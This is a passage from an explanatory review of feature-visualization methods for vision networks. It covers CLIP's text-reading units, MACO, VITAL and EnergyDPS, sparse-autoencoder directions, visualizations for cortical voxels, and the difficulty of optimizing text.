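Researchers choose the theme of each image, so letters in an image made with the text theme are weak evidence that the unit responds to text. The team also looked at dataset examples and at which words, drawn as pictures, activated each unit most. They classified 50 sampled units themselves and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they sorted about 650 images without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images that activated it above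 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

A classification experiment gave further evidence that CLIP reads text. The team wrote a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the altered images with a linear classifier built on CLIP. The word "trash" changed the prediction to "waste container" for 95% of the photographs, and "shark" changed it to "great white shark" for 62%. These tests do not depend on the optimized images. The team had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and could not explain why.

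### Fixing the strength of every frequency

Fel and colleagues dealt with the excess of high frequencies directly. Their method, MACO, describes each wave by its magnitude *r*, which is its strength, and its phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. It fixes every magnitude at the average for natural photographs and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[*a*(τ(*F*⁻¹(*r*e^(iφ))))]

*F*⁻¹ converts the waves into an image, τ is a random transformation, and *a* is the activation of the chosen unit. The 2017 method instead computes the image as *F*⁻¹(*w* ⊙ z), where *w* holds the scaling factors and z can take any value.

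In the earlier row of 128 pixels, the scaling factors were 128 for the slowest wave and 2 for the fastest. If the search raises the fast wave's number in z from 1 to 200 and leaves the slow wave's at 1, the fast wave's strength rises to 400 while the slow wave's stays at 128. Under MACO, the strengths would stay at 2 and 128 however long the search ran. Objects can still appear in the image, because an edge forms wherever the phases make many waves rise at the same place. Experiments on human vision also suggest that people recognize objects more by phase than by magnitude.

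MACO needs only two transformations, random crops and added noise, instead of the ten in Lucid. It also averages the gradients from all the steps to find the parts of the image that mattered most to the search, and makes the rest transparent.

The researchers tested 500 class images per method on three networks. For a ResNet, six other classifiers each recognized between 82% and 97% of MACO's images, compared with 20% to 64% of those from the 2017 method. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for the 2017 method. MACO's images were also closer to real photographs by two measures based on network activations.

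The 174-person experiment described earlier used the covered-photograph task from 2021 to test class logits. MACO's images helped participants more than images from the 2017 method, which gave no significant advantage over having no images. Overall, participants found the task harder with the vision transformer than with ResNet-50 or VGG16.

Images that look more natural can activate a unit less. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's transparency, crops and noise, the average logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like real photographs. A fixed spectrum could also hide what a unit detects if that pattern needs unusually strong fine detail. The researchers acknowledge that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a misleading cue.

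### Matching the activations of real images

A natural spectrum doesn't prevent repetition, and MACO's images often contain the same motif many times. Görgün and colleagues addressed this with VITAL, which makes the activations in each channel of several layers follow the same distribution as in a set of real images, instead of maximizing the unit's activation.

For example, an optimized image might give a channel the activations 9, 1, 7 and 8 at four positions, while a photograph gives 0, 6, 1 and 0. The program sorts the photograph's values and assigns them to the optimized image's positions in order of rank:

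| Position | Optimized image | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |

The loss is the average squared difference, (9 + 1 + 49 + 49) / 4 = 27. Most of it comes from positions 3 and 4, so the search removes the extra copies of the pattern and keeps the strongest. The pattern's location in the photograph doesn't matter. If there are several reference images, the program first averages their sorted values.

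The references are random photographs of the class when visualizing a class, and the image patches that activate the unit most when visualizing a hidden unit. These patches may contain irrelevant things, such as grass behind a bird whose beak activates the unit, so VITAL multiplies each activation by its attribution to the unit before matching the distributions.

To measure whether the images were recognizable, Görgün and colleagues had CLIP name the class of each one. They also tested photographs that the original network had classified correctly:

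| Network | 2017 method | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt | 3% | 7% | 64% | 66% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5% | 9% | 59% | 71% |
| ViT-L-16 | 2% | 4% | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10% | 18% | 56% | 66% |

CLIP had no part in making the images, so this test is more independent than one using the network that produced them. For example, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 each recognized all of the images that an older method, DeepInversion, made from them, but CLIP recognized only 30% of the ResNet-50 images and 10% of the DenseNet-121 images.

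People also preferred VITAL's images in the user study described earlier, but both tests mainly measure whether a picture looks like its class or its reference images. Imitating real images also makes it harder to discover anything beyond the dataset. For example, if the strongest patches for the 2015 dog-face channel contained only dogs, VITAL would probably not reveal that the channel also responds to flowers.

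### Sampling instead of maximizing

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026, replaces the search for one best image with sampling from a distribution. It looks for the distribution *q* that stays closest to natural images while reaching a required average activation:

minimize KL(*q* ‖ *p*), subject to E[*s*(x)] ≥ *m* for images x drawn from *q*

Here *p* is the distribution of natural images, *s*(x) is the activation of the chosen feature, and *m* is the required average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far *q* departs from *p*. The solution is:

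*q*(x) ∝ *p*(x) exp(β*s*(x))

A larger β gives more weight to strong activations. Suppose 90% of natural images have an activation of 0, 9% have 1 and 1% have 2. With β = 3, the shares in *q* become 13%, 27% and 60%. Ordinary maximization would produce only images with an activation of 2, or more extreme ones that never occur in nature.

The paper's method, EnergyDPS, generates pictures with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a picture through many small steps. After each step, the program estimates the finished picture, computes the gradient of the feature's activation for that estimate, and adjusts the unfinished picture in the direction that increases the activation.

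The researchers compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that activate a feature. They tested 100 features from DINOv3 and adjusted each method to reach similar activations. They did not test VITAL.

| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality, QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
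| Image quality, NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity of the shared concept, human raters (1 to 4) | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The two quality scores come from programs that assess how good a picture looks. The clarity ratings are more relevant, but they come from the small pilot study described earlier. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimization.

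The objective also preserves correlations. Images with equal activations have the same *exp*(β*s*), so *q* keeps their natural proportions. If a feature detects grass and half of equally grassy photographs contain cows, half of the corresponding samples will contain cows too. Comparing many samples can reveal that the feature does not depend on cows, but not if all the grassy photographs contain them. The diffusion model can also add objects that the network under study never learned, as the image generators of 2016 could.

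### Directions from sparse autoencoders

DINOv3's features in that test were directions instead of neurons, found by a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Earlier research on CLIP had suggested why using directions might help. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, CLIP could often recognize photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city. They suspected that CLIP represented it as a direction or a more complex shape in activation space.

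In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto compared neurons and sparse autoencoder features as targets for feature visualization. For each photograph, they used integrated gradients to find the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction, then used MACO to make an image that activated all six. They repeated this with six autoencoder features, treating the autoencoder as an extra layer of the network.

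They then checked whether the classifier gave the new image the same label as the photograph. For a vision transformer, the labels matched 11% of the time with neurons as targets and 99% with autoencoder features. For ResNet-50, the rate fell from 92% to 83%. The optimization method was the same, so some of the difficulty with transformers seems to come from choosing neurons as targets. This test used only the classifier's output, so it doesn't show that people understand the new images better.

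Researchers can also test a name suggested by an image for a direction by changing the network. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) optimized an image for one autoencoder feature in a ResNet-18 and got the dimpled texture of a golf ball. When Flovik changed the weights to suppress a feature associated with churches, accuracy for the church class fell to nearly zero, while accuracy for the other classes hardly changed.

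### Images for the human visual cortex

Neuroscientists can use the same method if they have a model that predicts brain activity from pictures. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), Shinkle and Lescroart built one from Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1. They reduced the network's activations to about 78,000 numbers per movie frame and fitted weighted sums of these numbers to brain scans of people watching movie clips. Each sum predicts the response of one voxel, a small block of brain tissue.

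The sums act as an extra layer, so a program can optimize an image for a voxel as it would for a unit. The researchers optimized each image's Fourier coefficients over 2,500 steps, using random transformations. The images showed eyes and mouths for voxels in face-selective areas, and buildings and streets for voxels in scene-selective areas. For voxels in an early visual area, they showed high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field that each voxel was known to cover.

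They then made images for five whole brain regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. Images based on four people's data also worked on four new people, with significant differences in three regions.

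The researchers measured success by brain responses, which is a stronger test than judging whether the images look right. The results support the claim that the images activate the intended regions. But a face could activate a region because of its eyes, its outline or something else, and the experiment does not show which.

### Why text is harder to optimize

A program can improve an image by following the gradient and changing pixels slightly, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is no small step from "cat" towards "dog". Language models turn tokens into vectors, which a program can optimize, but the resulting vectors may not correspond to any real token. The gradient also doesn't reliably predict the effect of replacing one token with another, because the change is so large. Trying every text is impossible too, since with 50,000 possible tokens there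 are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

Goh and colleagues tried to optimize text using CLIP's language side, a transformer that reads captions. They chose a unit on the vision side and searched for the caption that best matched it, using hill climbing, which makes changes to the text and keeps those that improve the match. For a unit that responds to shocked faces, one result was "omg! ftheshockedcofphie". For a happiness unit, one result was "love a smile like this !rohmatyrevolt".

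The recognizable words fit what the team already believed about the units, but the texts also contain strings that mean nothing to a reader, much like the speckle in unregularized images. The team picked the examples from a set of 28 and judged them by eye. They also searched for captions that matched a vision unit, so the results don't directly show what units on the language side detect.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that tokens help researchers interpret a result by giving them definite units to attach a meaning to. Images have no such fixed units, so it can be harder to connect a vision model's features to concepts and check the connection.
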